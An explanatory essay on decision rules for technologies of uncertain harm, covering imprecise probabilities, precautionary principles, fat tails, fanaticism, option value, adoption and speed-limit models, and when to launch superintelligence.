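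Ellsberg's urn shows why someone might want to use a set of probability distributions instead of one. The urn holds 90 marbles, 30 red and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite, because yellow is in both bets. No single distribution fits both choices, but a set in which the chance of blue ranges from zero to two-thirds does, if people prefer bets whose odds they know. Some economists think people simply suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it.

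Each committee member updates separately on new evidence. Suppose their estimates of the chance that a technology is harmful run from 1 to 20 percent, and a test gives a result that is ten times as likely if the technology is harmful as if it is not. The estimates then run from about 9 to 71 percent. But if they had started at 0 to 100 percent, they would still run from 0 to 100 percent after any amount of such evidence, so an analyst who refuses to rule out any probability at the start cannot learn from the evidence.

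### Clearly and plausibly net harmful

A careful way to use a set of probability distributions is the *unanimity rule*, which ranks one option above another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, say that a person can convince others that choices passing this test are right.

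The rule suggests a working definition, though not a standard one in economics. A technology is *clearly net harmful* if it has a lower expected value than the best available alternative on every defensible set of assumptions, and *plausibly net harmful* if it does so on only some of them. These assumptions include probabilities and values, such as how much weight to give future people. Leaded petrol was clearly net harmful. In Clancy's model, if the future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare, a year of science is plausibly net harmful because it has a lower expected value than the alternative on the experts' forecasts but not on the superforecasters'.

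A technology can also be worth allowing whatever the probabilities are. In one of Sunstein's examples, a new technology costs $500 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $600 million and $500 billion. Even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, so a ban would be a mistake.

With three or more options, the definition can rule out an option that pairwise comparisons would keep. Suppose full speed is worth between −10 and +10 units, depending on the distribution, and stopping is worth the negative of that amount. A weak restriction is worth −1 on every distribution. It is clearly net harmful, because on every distribution either full speed or stopping is worth at least zero. But neither of them beats it on every distribution, so pairwise comparisons would never eliminate it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues examine this kind of difference between the two methods in *Extensions of Expected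 Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*.

The result depends largely on which assumptions count as "defensible". A critic who admits far-fetched assumptions can make almost any technology plausibly net harmful, and an enthusiast who admits only one forecast can remove the uncertainty from the analysis. The definition requires people to state which assumptions they are excluding, but it doesn't establish whether they are right to exclude them.

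### Four rules and one technology

The definition can be used to classify a technology as plausibly harmful, but not to decide what to do about it. In the example below, the chance that a technology is harmful lies between 1 and 20 percent, with a best guess of 3 percent. Developers can continue at full speed, restrict it to a few closely watched uses, or stop. All values are in units, with stopping set at zero.

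| Option | Value if harmless | Value if harmful | Expected value at 3 percent | Expected value from 1 to 20 percent | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | +10 | −90 | 7.0 | 9.0 to −10.0 | 90 |
| Restrict | +6 | −8 | 5.6 | 5.9 to 3.2 | 8 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Four common rules lead to four different verdicts:

- **Expected value at the best guess** favours full speed, with 7.0 units.
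- **Maximin**, which chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome, favours stopping.
- **Minimax regret** favours restriction. Regret is the gap between what an option delivers and what the best option would have delivered in the same circumstances. Stopping a harmless technology forgoes 10 units and continuing with a harmful one loses 90, but restriction is never more than 8 units from the best.
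- **The unanimity rule** eliminates stopping, because restriction is better at every probability from 1 to 20 percent. It cannot rank the other two.

Full speed is plausibly net harmful here, because restriction has a higher expected value once the probability of harm exceeds about 4.7 percent. Raising the best guess from 3 to 5 percent would therefore change which option is better, and that is a tiny change when forecasts differ by a factor of 160.

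A more serious problem with maximin is that it ignores probability altogether, so it recommends stopping even though every member of the committee thinks restriction is better. A common fix is to compare each option's lowest *expected value* across the set of probabilities. These are −10 for full speed, 3.2 for restriction and 0 for stopping, so restriction wins. Gilboa and colleagues show that, under a few technical conditions, a person who follows the unanimity rule and otherwise prefers a certain outcome to an uncertain one will choose by the lowest expected value. They acknowledge that this preference for certainty is extreme, and that one could use a smaller set of probabilities instead.

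The results of both versions of maximin also depend on the assumption that stopping is safe. Suppose there were a third possibility, in which a disaster causes a loss of 100 units unless some version of the technology prevents it. Stopping would then have the worst outcome in the table, and maximin would favour restriction.

Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the choice even if the new option is not chosen. For example, a programme of defences might lose 5 units if the technology is harmless and gain 5 if it is harmful. Adding it raises restriction's largest regret from 8 to 13, because the defences would have done better in the harmful case. Stopping's largest regret stays at 10, so stopping replaces restriction as the choice. A lobbyist could therefore change the result by proposing an option that would not itself be chosen.

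The unanimity rule is the hardest to fault when it gives an answer, but it often gives none. For those cases, Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, assumes *inertia*, which means that people leave the status quo only for something they prefer to it. If the only options were full speed and stopping, a technology already in use would continue and a new one would never start, even if the evidence about both were the same. Inertia therefore turns the problem into a dispute about who has the burden of proof.

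The rule can also go wrong over a series of decisions. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and the other does the reverse. Someone who knows nothing about the coin may reasonably refuse each bet on its own, but accepting both guarantees a profit of 5. Likewise, a regulator who assesses two technologies separately could reject both, even if each would protect against the failure of the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some rules for sets of probabilities forbid refusing both bets but have odd consequences in other cases.

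*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) also applies several rules to one numerical example to show how they differ. No rule is neutral. In the table, however, restriction is the only option that none of the four rules ranks last or eliminates. This is a reason to look for a similar option before arguing about which rule is right.

### Precautionary principles

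Maximin is easiest to defend when there is little to gain from gambling. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule made sense when three conditions hold: people cannot assign reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what they can secure, and the worst outcomes are unacceptable. Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. *'We simply do not know'* objects that this makes the principle close to trivial, because anyone would give up a gain they hardly care about to avoid a catastrophe. Few disputed technologies meet the second condition. For example, someone who thinks superintelligence could cure ageing cares a lot about the potential gains.

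The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarizes the general idea of the precautionary principle as "better safe than sorry". Part of the motivation is that regulators often disregarded dangers such as asbestos until scientists had proved the harm, which was too late for many people. The standard objection is that every course of action carries some risk. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* (Sunstein 2005) argues that the principle "approaches incoherence" because it condemns the precautions it appears to require. For example, banning a new vaccine platform prevents unknown side effects but leaves people exposed to the next epidemic.

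Sunstein's own solution is to narrow the principle. His 2007 book *Worst-Case Scenarios* defends one version for catastrophic harms and another for irreversible ones. Under the first, governments should take unlikely catastrophes seriously and pay some extra to insure against them, while counting the cost of precautions and any new dangers they create. The second justifies paying to keep options open. If both courses of action could end in catastrophe, regulators have to compare them. This avoids the incoherence, but it makes the principle little different from a cost-benefit analysis that gives extra weight to large losses.

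Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, keeps more of the original idea. He treats the principle as a template with blanks for how serious the harm is, how strong the evidence must be, and what precaution to take. One version he favours would phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. The chosen version must satisfy *proportionality*, which consists of two tests, according to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. *Consistency* requires that the version not recommend against its own precaution. *Efficiency* requires choosing cheaper precautions over more expensive ones.

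Suppose a government is considering a halt to all biological research because engineered pathogens could cause a catastrophe. The halt could plausibly cause one too, since a natural pandemic might arrive before anyone had a vaccine, so it fails the consistency test. A ban on making pathogens more transmissible might pass, because vaccine research could continue. Steel's answer to the incoherence objection works well when a narrower precaution like this exists. If every available precaution could plausibly cause a catastrophe, no version of the precautionary principle that requires only a plausible mechanism passes the test, and the government has to demand stronger evidence or use another method.

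Nassim Taleb and colleagues (2014) restrict the precautionary principle to *ruin*, meaning irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. They argue that even a small risk of ruin becomes unacceptable when it is repeated. If each use of a technology has a 0.1 percent chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 1,000 uses is 0.999^1000, or 37 percent, and for 10,000 uses it is about 0.005 percent. Ordinary gains cannot compensate, because they end at the first ruin. Taleb and colleagues therefore want near-certainty of safety before anyone takes such a risk. They leave local harms, however serious, to ordinary risk management. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops, because the crops can spread, but treat the risks of nuclear power as largely local.

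They reply that the losses from stopping are usually recoverable, while ruin is permanent. This is persuasive if the world is safe without the technology. But if a society still faces a 0.1 percent annual risk of ruin after stopping, it also has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. The calculation also assumes that the annual risk stays constant, while experience with a technology may reduce it.

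The three versions would lead to the same decision about an engineered virus that offers little benefit and might spread worldwide, but to different decisions about technologies with large benefits. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* distinguishes the Rio Declaration, which calls only for cost-effective precautions, from stronger versions that can require caution even when cost-benefit analysis would not. Sunstein notes that genetically modified crops and nuclear power were once leading examples of when to apply maximin, and that both examples now look out of date.

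### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman used the methods of cost-benefit analysis to challenge it. He proved what he called the *dismal theorem*, which states that the expected loss has no finite value if extreme outcomes are likely enough. A distribution has a *fat tail* if the probability of outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme.

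The table shows how this can happen. Utility has a curvature of 2, as in Jones's middle case, so a fall to one-tenth of present consumption lowers utility by about 10 units and a fall to one-hundredth lowers it by about 100.

| Consumption falls to | Loss of utility | Probability, fatter tail | Expected loss | Probability, thinner tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
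| 1/100 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 |

With the thinner tail, the expected losses add up to about 0.011 however far the table continues, but with the fatter tail every new row adds another 0.01, so the total grows without limit. Weitzman's own tail is fatter still. He assumes that analysts have to estimate how variable future consumption is from limited data. This leaves so much doubt about extremes that each further tenfold fall is eventually only slightly less likely than the one before. Strictly, his theorem is about the value of a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption, which becomes infinite for the same reason.

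The result assumes that the tail stays fat down to zero consumption and that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. William Nordhaus, in papers from 2009 and 2011, replied that the result depends heavily on the second assumption. That assumption implies that society should pay an unlimited amount to remove even the tiniest chance of losing all consumption, and nobody behaves this way about asteroids or risks to their own life. He also argued that a climate catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together, including a failure to change policy as the warning signs appeared.

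Jones's model supports Nordhaus on the utility function. The model assigns zero to being dead and 6 units a year to an average American's life today, so death is a loss of 6 units a year. With a curvature of 2, a fall to one-tenth of present consumption (the first row of the table) is already a larger loss. The function in effect ranks life at that level below death, though economists estimated it from the choices of people who were nowhere near that poor. If death is the worst thing that can happen to a person, the expected loss is finite.

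Weitzman accepted that the tail must end somewhere, so he did not conclude that society should spend everything on climate policy. His point was that the answer depends on where the analyst ends it. If the fatter tail in the table ends at one-thousandth of present consumption, the expected loss is 0.03. If it ends at one-billionth, the loss is 0.09. No data could settle which endpoint is right. This warning still holds despite Nordhaus's criticism, and it applies to any technology whose verdict depends mostly on outcomes far outside experience.

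### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Even if each person's loss is capped, the total loss can still be enormous because the number of people is not capped. If 10 quadrillion future lives are at stake, as Bostrom claimed in 2013, a one-in-a-trillion increase in the risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10,000 lives. A new medicine certain to save 5,000 people would then do net harm in expectation if it raised extinction risk by that much, and nobody can measure a risk so small. Philosophers call it *fanaticism* when tiny probabilities of enormous gains or losses outweigh everything else.

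The conclusion that a tiny chance of an enormous loss can be worse than a certain small loss is hard to avoid without giving up something that seems obvious. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, sets out the difficulty. A version for losses starts with the certain death of one person. Each step makes the number of deaths ten times as large and reduces the probability by 1 percent of its current value. The first step gives a 99 percent chance that ten people die, which most people would agree is worse. After 2,000 steps, the probability is 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion, and the number of deaths has 2,001 digits. If every step made things worse, this remote chance is worse than the one certain death.

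There are four main ways to respond.

One option is to **ignore very small probabilities**. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. Under that rule, Compton's three-in-a-million limit for igniting the atmosphere would have been needlessly strict. But risks add up. If 10,000 experiments each have a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe, each is far below Buffon's limit, but together they carry a risk of about 0.1 percent, ten times the limit. The result therefore depends on whether one assesses a single experiment or the whole programme. The rule also gives no reason to remove an ignored risk, even when doing so has no downside.

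**One option is to put a ceiling on value.** If no loss can count for more than, say, a million times the gain, a loss with a probability far below one in a million cannot outweigh the gain. But near the ceiling, an assessor would be almost indifferent between losing one enormous future and losing another a thousand times as large. The height of the ceiling would also be as hard to justify as Weitzman's cut-off.

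One approach is to give claims of larger losses lower probabilities. If a claim of ten times the loss is at least ten times less likely to be true, its expected loss is no greater, so the largest claims no longer dominate the decision. This is sensible when someone claims a huge loss without explaining how it would happen. It is less convincing when the stakes follow from ordinary facts, such as how long the Earth will remain habitable, because their size is then no reason to doubt them.

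One option is to **accept fanaticism**. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that the alternatives have consequences at least as strange. The drawback is that policy would follow the most extreme hypothesis anyone can think of. Fanaticism also does not reliably favour caution. A tiny chance that the technology would one day prevent extinction is as strong a reason to continue as an equal chance of it causing extinction is to stop, so the decision would depend on which of two unmeasurable probabilities was larger.

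None of this is a reason to ignore the larger risks in dispute. A 2 percent chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity is about as likely as throwing two sixes with a pair of dice, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. Fanaticism is a problem for an argument when its conclusion depends on probabilities that no evidence can distinguish from zero.

### Cluelessness

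Even a technology with no obvious path to catastrophe will affect who is born, how rich later societies become and which discoveries follow. These effects could be far larger than the immediate ones. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about such effects. Helping someone across the road might eventually lead to the birth of a tyrant, but it might equally prevent one. With no evidence either way, the possibilities cancel, so she thinks this *simple* cluelessness is harmless. *Complex* cluelessness arises when there are serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for example, may change population size in ways that could do good or harm for generations.

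Faster economic growth is a similar case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give reasons to think it would help humanity get through a dangerous period, and Thorstad gives reasons to doubt that the period will end. Unlike the stories about the tyrant, these arguments do not cancel out.

Suppose a technology has a near-term benefit of 10 units, and its long-run effect lies anywhere between −1,000 and +1,000. Its total value relative to stopping then lies between −990 and +1,010, so either continuing or stopping could plausibly be the more harmful choice. The unanimity rule, which the forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* calls a natural extension of expected value, therefore permits both. It is a mistake to argue for either going ahead or stopping on the grounds that nobody knows the long-run effects.

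Someone who uses a single precise probability distribution will still get an answer. If their long-run estimates average +1, continuing is worth 11 units, and if they average −11, it is worth −1. But with a range of 2,000 units, the evidence is hardly enough to tell +1 from −11. One could also leave out effects that nobody can foresee and count only the 10 units. Most governments decide this way in practice, but it needs a moral justification, because the people affected in the long run are as real as anyone else.

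Cluelessness matters less when two options share the same unknown effects. Nobody in 1922 could have predicted what cars would do to cities, the climate or the balance of power between nations. But people would have driven cars with or without lead in the fuel, so most of those effects were irrelevant to the choice between the two. That left mainly a modest gain in engine performance to weigh against damage to health. The same reasoning helps when assessors compare two laboratories' safety rules, or two ways of releasing the same product. It helps much less with a choice between developing a technology and abandoning it, because the unknown long-run effects then differ between the options.

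## Is it better to go on, slow down or wait?

The rules so far compare options using the evidence available now, but a developer or a government can often wait and learn more before deciding. *Option value* is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, brought the idea into economics in 1974 with environmental decisions in mind. They showed that if a step cannot be undone and better information is coming, it may be better to postpone a project that has positive expected value today, even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

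### Finding out first

Suppose a technology gains 3 units with probability 0.8 and loses 10 with probability 0.2. Going on is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4 units, so it is better than stopping. Now suppose that waiting a year reduces the gain by a tenth and reveals whether the technology is harmful. The developer will then go on only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 2.7 = 2.16 units. The option value is the difference, 1.76 units.

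Waiting would still be the better choice if it reduced the gain by as much as 83 percent. The developer might learn nothing during the year and have to decide on the old odds, but waiting is still better as long as the chance of learning the truth is above 12 percent.

If the only way to learn whether the technology brings a gain or a loss is to use it, waiting a year doesn't help, because the odds stay the same and a tenth of the gain is forgone. A small trial may help. Suppose using the technology at a tenth of full scale for a year is enough to find out, and brings a tenth of that year's gain or a tenth of the loss. The trial is then worth 0.8 × 2.73 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.98 units.

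| Option | Value if time reveals the truth | Value if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Go on at full scale | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 2.16 | 0.16 |
| Try it at a tenth of full scale for a year | 1.98 | 1.98 |

All these figures assume that the loss is permanent. If the developer could withdraw the technology after a year of full use and lose only 1 unit, going on would be worth 2.2 units, slightly more than waiting.

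People tend to lose the ability to withdraw a technology as they learn more about it. David Collingridge described this problem, now known as *Collingridge's dilemma*, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can easily change a new technology, but they can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, firms, habits and laws have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Because harms are so hard to foresee, Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that leave mistakes easy to correct. A small trial follows this advice if the harm stays in proportion to the size of the trial. With an engineered virus it might not, because a small release could spread as far as a large one.

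### Gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There is a probability μ that the new technology will lead to a disaster, meaning that its uses prove harmful. If it will, the disaster arrives at a rate of λ a year. Any sector using the technology at that point has a chance η of being unable to switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after they are known to harm learning.

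Every year without a disaster is good news. If μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent, μ falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and 3 percent after 40. A sector should switch when

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector cannot switch back).

The product of the first three terms is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and traps the sector. The loss is largest in the sectors with the most potential for harm, so they should switch last. The best path for the whole economy typically starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure no disaster will happen.

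In an example from the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) set the damage at one to five times a sector's output and η at one half. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year and society discounts the future at 4 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

Surprisingly, a better technology can spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, the model ties damage to capability, so a technology that improves faster also becomes more dangerous faster. Second, when output grows almost as fast as society discounts it, a delay loses little value. By the model's equations, though, the first sectors should switch sooner when growth is faster, after about 9 years instead of 18, while the most dangerous ones should switch later. If the damage stayed the same size as the technology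 improved, faster growth would be a reason to switch earlier.

The waits are also long because the example assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so delaying early on forgoes almost no benefit. If the new technology started 50 percent more productive and improved by 2.6 percent a year, then under the same equations about 12 percent of sectors would switch immediately and all of them within 30 years. The example is therefore better evidence for the shape of the adoption path than for how long adoption should take.

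Without regulation, firms switch to a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. Pervasive disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know the damage in every sector, including the share that firms would bear. A single tax on all sectors would delay the switch without changing the order.

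Acemoglu and Lensman propose letting sectors adopt a technology freely if their potential harm is below some level, and barring the others until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind is better than no regulation if firms in every sector bear less than the full damage. The government needs to know only which sectors are the most dangerous, and it can lift the ban once a disaster has become unlikely enough. However, the model assumes that damage occurs only in the sectors that use the technology. If a single permitted use could cause a catastrophe everywhere, barring other sectors would not prevent it.

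### Learning through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this simplification on the grounds that people can recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls it "lab learning" and shows how strongly the conclusions depend on it. In his own model, the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of possible uses that have adopted the technology, so society learns nothing without adoption and is certain to learn the truth at full adoption.

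Suppose a technology gains 3 units in a year of full use if it is harmless and loses 10 if it is harmful, and the second year counts for 90 percent as much as the first. For one year alone, the break-even probability of harm is 3/13, or 23 percent. If the first year of full use also reveals whether the technology is harmful, and a regulator can then withdraw it, the break-even probability over two years rises to 36 percent. With a 30 percent chance of harm, the first year has an expected value of −0.9 units and the second 0.9 × 0.7 × 3 = 1.89, so going ahead has a positive expected value of 0.99 units.

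If nobody can withdraw the technology, each additional use in the first year provides information but also makes more of the harm permanent. Partial adoption may then be the best choice.

| Probability that the technology is harmful | Best first-year use if reversible | Best first-year use if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Full | Full |
| 20 percent | Full | 61 percent |
| 25 percent | Full | 44 percent |
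| 30 percent | Full | None |
| 40 percent | None | None |

These figures come from solving the model directly, because two formulas in the January 2024 manuscript appear to contain slips. One has a minus sign where the proof implies a plus. The other would allow irreversible adoption at a 30 percent chance of harm in this example, even though adoption would then have a negative expected value. The slips don't affect the main conclusions that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, and that it does so more strongly if adoption is reversible. The abstract of the published article, Gans (2025), repeats both conclusions.

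Small trials are worth less under Gans's assumption. In the earlier example, a trial at a tenth of full scale was worth 1.98 units because it was certain to reveal whether the technology was harmful. If it has only a 10 percent chance of exposing a harmful technology, it is worth 0.36 units, less than going straight to full scale. Whether to start small therefore depends on how well a small trial can detect the harm. If 1 percent of users suffer an obvious injury, a few hundred users are enough to detect it, but a gradual loss of trust in the news may not show up until most people are affected.

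Gans has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which resemble those of earlier information technologies. Such harms usually appear first as limited damage that a government can respond to. His argument is much weaker for a catastrophe, whose first clear sign may be the catastrophe itself. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption also has a weakness, because waiting alone may produce very little knowledge. Gans points out that a government that chooses to delay needs policies to ensure that learning takes place. If nobody studies the technology during a pause, waiting only postpones the benefits.

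A developer can also test a product on a limited group before general release. A May 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited experiment, then use the experiment's results to decide between full release and withdrawal. In the paper's model, this achieves the best possible outcome for society, but a tax on expected harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs.

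### A limit on speed

People learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, and the two can interact. Giving a drug to a million people for a month will reveal its common side effects, but not one that takes ten years to develop. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In each period, a developer decides how far to scale a technology, under rules set by a regulator who doesn't know exactly what the developer wants or what it has learned.

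They find that the best rule in the worst case is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the technology may scale in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information, and revises it as evidence arrives. The developer may not exceed the cap and pays nothing for staying at or below it.

The earlier trial illustrates why a cap might be needed. Suppose the trial is certain to reveal the truth, and the developer would bear only 1 of the 10 units of loss. For the developer, going straight to full scale is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 units, slightly more than the 2.16 from starting with the trial. For society, full scale is worth 0.4 units and the trial 1.98. A cap at a tenth of full scale for the first year would make the developer start with the trial, the better option for society. If the technology turns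 out to be safe, the delay will have reduced its benefits by 0.27 units.

The proof has two parts. First, no rule can guarantee more than the value of the path the regulator would have chosen itself, because the developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no rule can do better than that path. Second, the cap never does worse than that path. A developer that wants to go faster has to stop at the cap. One that goes slower must have a reason, such as private evidence of danger or a wish to keep its options open. Since the developer bears less of the harm than society does, any caution that is worthwhile for the developer is worth at least as much to society.

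Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, with a finite number of technology levels, the cap is the only rule that has this guarantee and that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This matters because developers who don't expect a rule to last will try to anticipate how it will change.

The result depends on three assumptions:

- Scaling up is irreversible.
- The developer learns at least as much as the regulator does.
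- The developer bears less of the harm than society, or receives an outsized share of the gains.

The second assumption could fail if outside researchers or the security services find a danger that the developer has missed. The developer's willingness to go slower than the cap would then no longer be a reliable safeguard. The third could fail if fear of lawsuits makes a developer more cautious than society would want, and a cap cannot make such a developer speed up.

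The theorem shows what form the rule should take, but not how high to set the cap. To set it, the regulator needs a probability of harm and a value for the gains and losses, which are the quantities in dispute. A regulator who accepted the superforecasters' figures would set a much higher cap than one who accepted the experts'. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them.

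In 2023, public figures signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged the call premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. The second reason is stronger, because a good outcome is only weak evidence that the risk was worth taking when even a technology with a 20 percent chance of causing harm will turn out harmless four times out of five.

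### Delay that makes a technology safer

Waiting can reduce a danger as well as reveal it, because engineers have time to develop safeguards and governments have time to pass laws. The simplest way to weigh this against the harms of delay is to ask which launch date gives someone alive today the best chance of living to see a technology launched successfully.

Let m be the person's chance of dying in each year before the launch. Let P be the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, and let k be the rate at which safety work reduces that probability. The chance of living to see a successful launch after t years is

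e^(−mt) × (1 − P × e^(−kt)).

The first factor shrinks as the person waits, and the second grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(m + k) × P × e^(−kt) = m, which rearranges to P × e^(−kt) = m/(m + k).

The left-hand side is the risk at the time of launch. So it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to m/(m + k), or immediately if it is already lower. Bostrom uses a fuller version of this model for superintelligence and cites a simpler 2021 model by Binder, which balances a background risk of extinction against the one-off risk of a launch.

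If people have 40 years left to live on average, m is 2.5 percent. If safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 0.025/0.125, or 20 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent takes about nine years to fall that far. The first two rows of the table below apply the formula to individuals, and the last two apply it to humanity's survival, with m as the background risk of extinction.

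| Whose survival | Annual risk while waiting (m) | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with 10 years left | 10 percent | 50 percent | None |
| A person with 40 years left | 2.5 percent | 20 percent | 9 years |
| Humanity, with a 0.1 percent background risk | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 39 years |
| Humanity, with natural risks only | 1 in 870,000 | 0.001 percent | 107 years |

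The choice of whose survival counts therefore changes the acceptable risk by a factor of tens of thousands. The longest waits also require safety work to keep cutting the risk by 10 percent a year for decades, which may be too much to expect.

The option to wait greatly lowers the acceptable risk. When the only alternative to launching superintelligence was never to launch it, Bostrom's break-even risk was 97 percent. Here, launching at any risk above 20 percent would be a mistake, because the same person could do better by waiting. Even an infinitely good life after launch would not change this. If people discount the future at 3 percent a year, the limit rises only to 5.5/15.5, or 35 percent, however good that life is.

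The exact date matters less than the decision to wait. With the same figures, the person's chance of seeing a successful launch changes as follows:

- 50 percent if the launch is immediate,
- 61 percent after five years,
- 64 percent after nine years,
- 61 percent after 15 years.

Misjudging the rate of safety progress could matter more. If the risk falls by only 2 percent a year, waiting nine years lowers the chance from 50 to 46 percent. Launching at once when progress is 10 percent a year loses more, 14 percentage points, so someone who finds the two rates equally likely should wait.

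Faster safety progress can make the best wait longer or shorter. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 2.5 percent a year or less, the person should launch at once, because waiting gains too little. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is about nine years. If it falls by 50 percent a year, the best wait is under five years, because the safety work is done sooner.

This formula ignores the value of life before launch, since it counts only the chance of reaching a successful launch. Bostrom includes the years that people live while they wait. If m₁ is annual mortality after a successful launch, the best risk at launch becomes

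(m − m₁)/(m + k).

If people can expect another 1,400 years after success, this figure is 19.4 percent, so the omission hardly matters. If they can expect only 60 years instead of 40, it is 6.7 percent, and the best wait grows from about nine years to 20. The omission is therefore safe only if the benefits are enormous. In the fuller model, never launching can even be the best choice if the risk is extremely high and safety work barely reduces it.

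### When to pause

Safety research is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. In Bostrom's multiphase model, progress is moderate until a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers cannot yet study one. Once it exists, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom assumes that progress is then very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, moderate for several years, and very slow after that.

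Suppose the risk falls at a rate of 200 percent a year for three months, then at 70 percent for a year, and then at 10 percent. (The decline compounds continuously, so a rate of 200 percent for three months cuts the risk by about 39 percent.) A risk that starts at 30 percent will be down to about 9 percent after 15 months. While progress is fast, the formula gives a best risk at launch of only 1 to 3 percent, so the developer should keep waiting. When progress slows to 10 percent a year, the best risk at launch rises to 20 percent, and the developer should launch because the risk is already below that. If the risk starts at 90 percent, it is still about 27 percent when progress slows, and the pause should last another three years.

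Bostrom finds the same pattern in his own scenarios, where the best pause often lasts months or a few years. If the decision-maker can also control how quickly the system arrives, it is often best to speed up the early phase and pause later, when each month of work improves safety more.

This strategy depends on the pause happening. Reaching the system five years early gives up five years of moderate safety progress. If that progress would have cut the risk by 10 percent a year, the risk on arrival is about 65 percent higher than it would have been. Very rapid progress during a pause could more than make up for this, but that progress is an assumption, and a company under pressure from competitors might skip the pause. The model also assumes that all the danger comes at launch. If the system could do damage while researchers are testing it, the pause would be riskier. Bostrom also warns that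 a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

Changes in ordinary mortality can also change the launch date. If nearly finished systems made the world more dangerous and doubled annual mortality to 5 percent, the risk at which to launch would rise from 20 to 33 percent, and the wait would shorten. Medical progress would have the opposite effect. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than 10 years does now.

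### A date or a policy

So far, the decision-maker has known the risk at every date. In Bostrom's safety-test model, the decision-maker knows only that the initial risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, all equally likely. Safety work reduces the risk as before, and researchers run a new test each time it has fallen by another fifth. The system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 40 percent risk fails four times out of ten. After each result, the decision-maker updates the probabilities of the possible risk levels and either launches or waits.

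The average risk starts at 50 percent, and safety work alone reduces it to 32 percent by the time of the second test. With the test results included, the estimated risk is about 13 percent for a system that has passed both tests and about 56 percent for one that has failed both. Someone who had fixed the launch date in advance would treat these two systems the same way.

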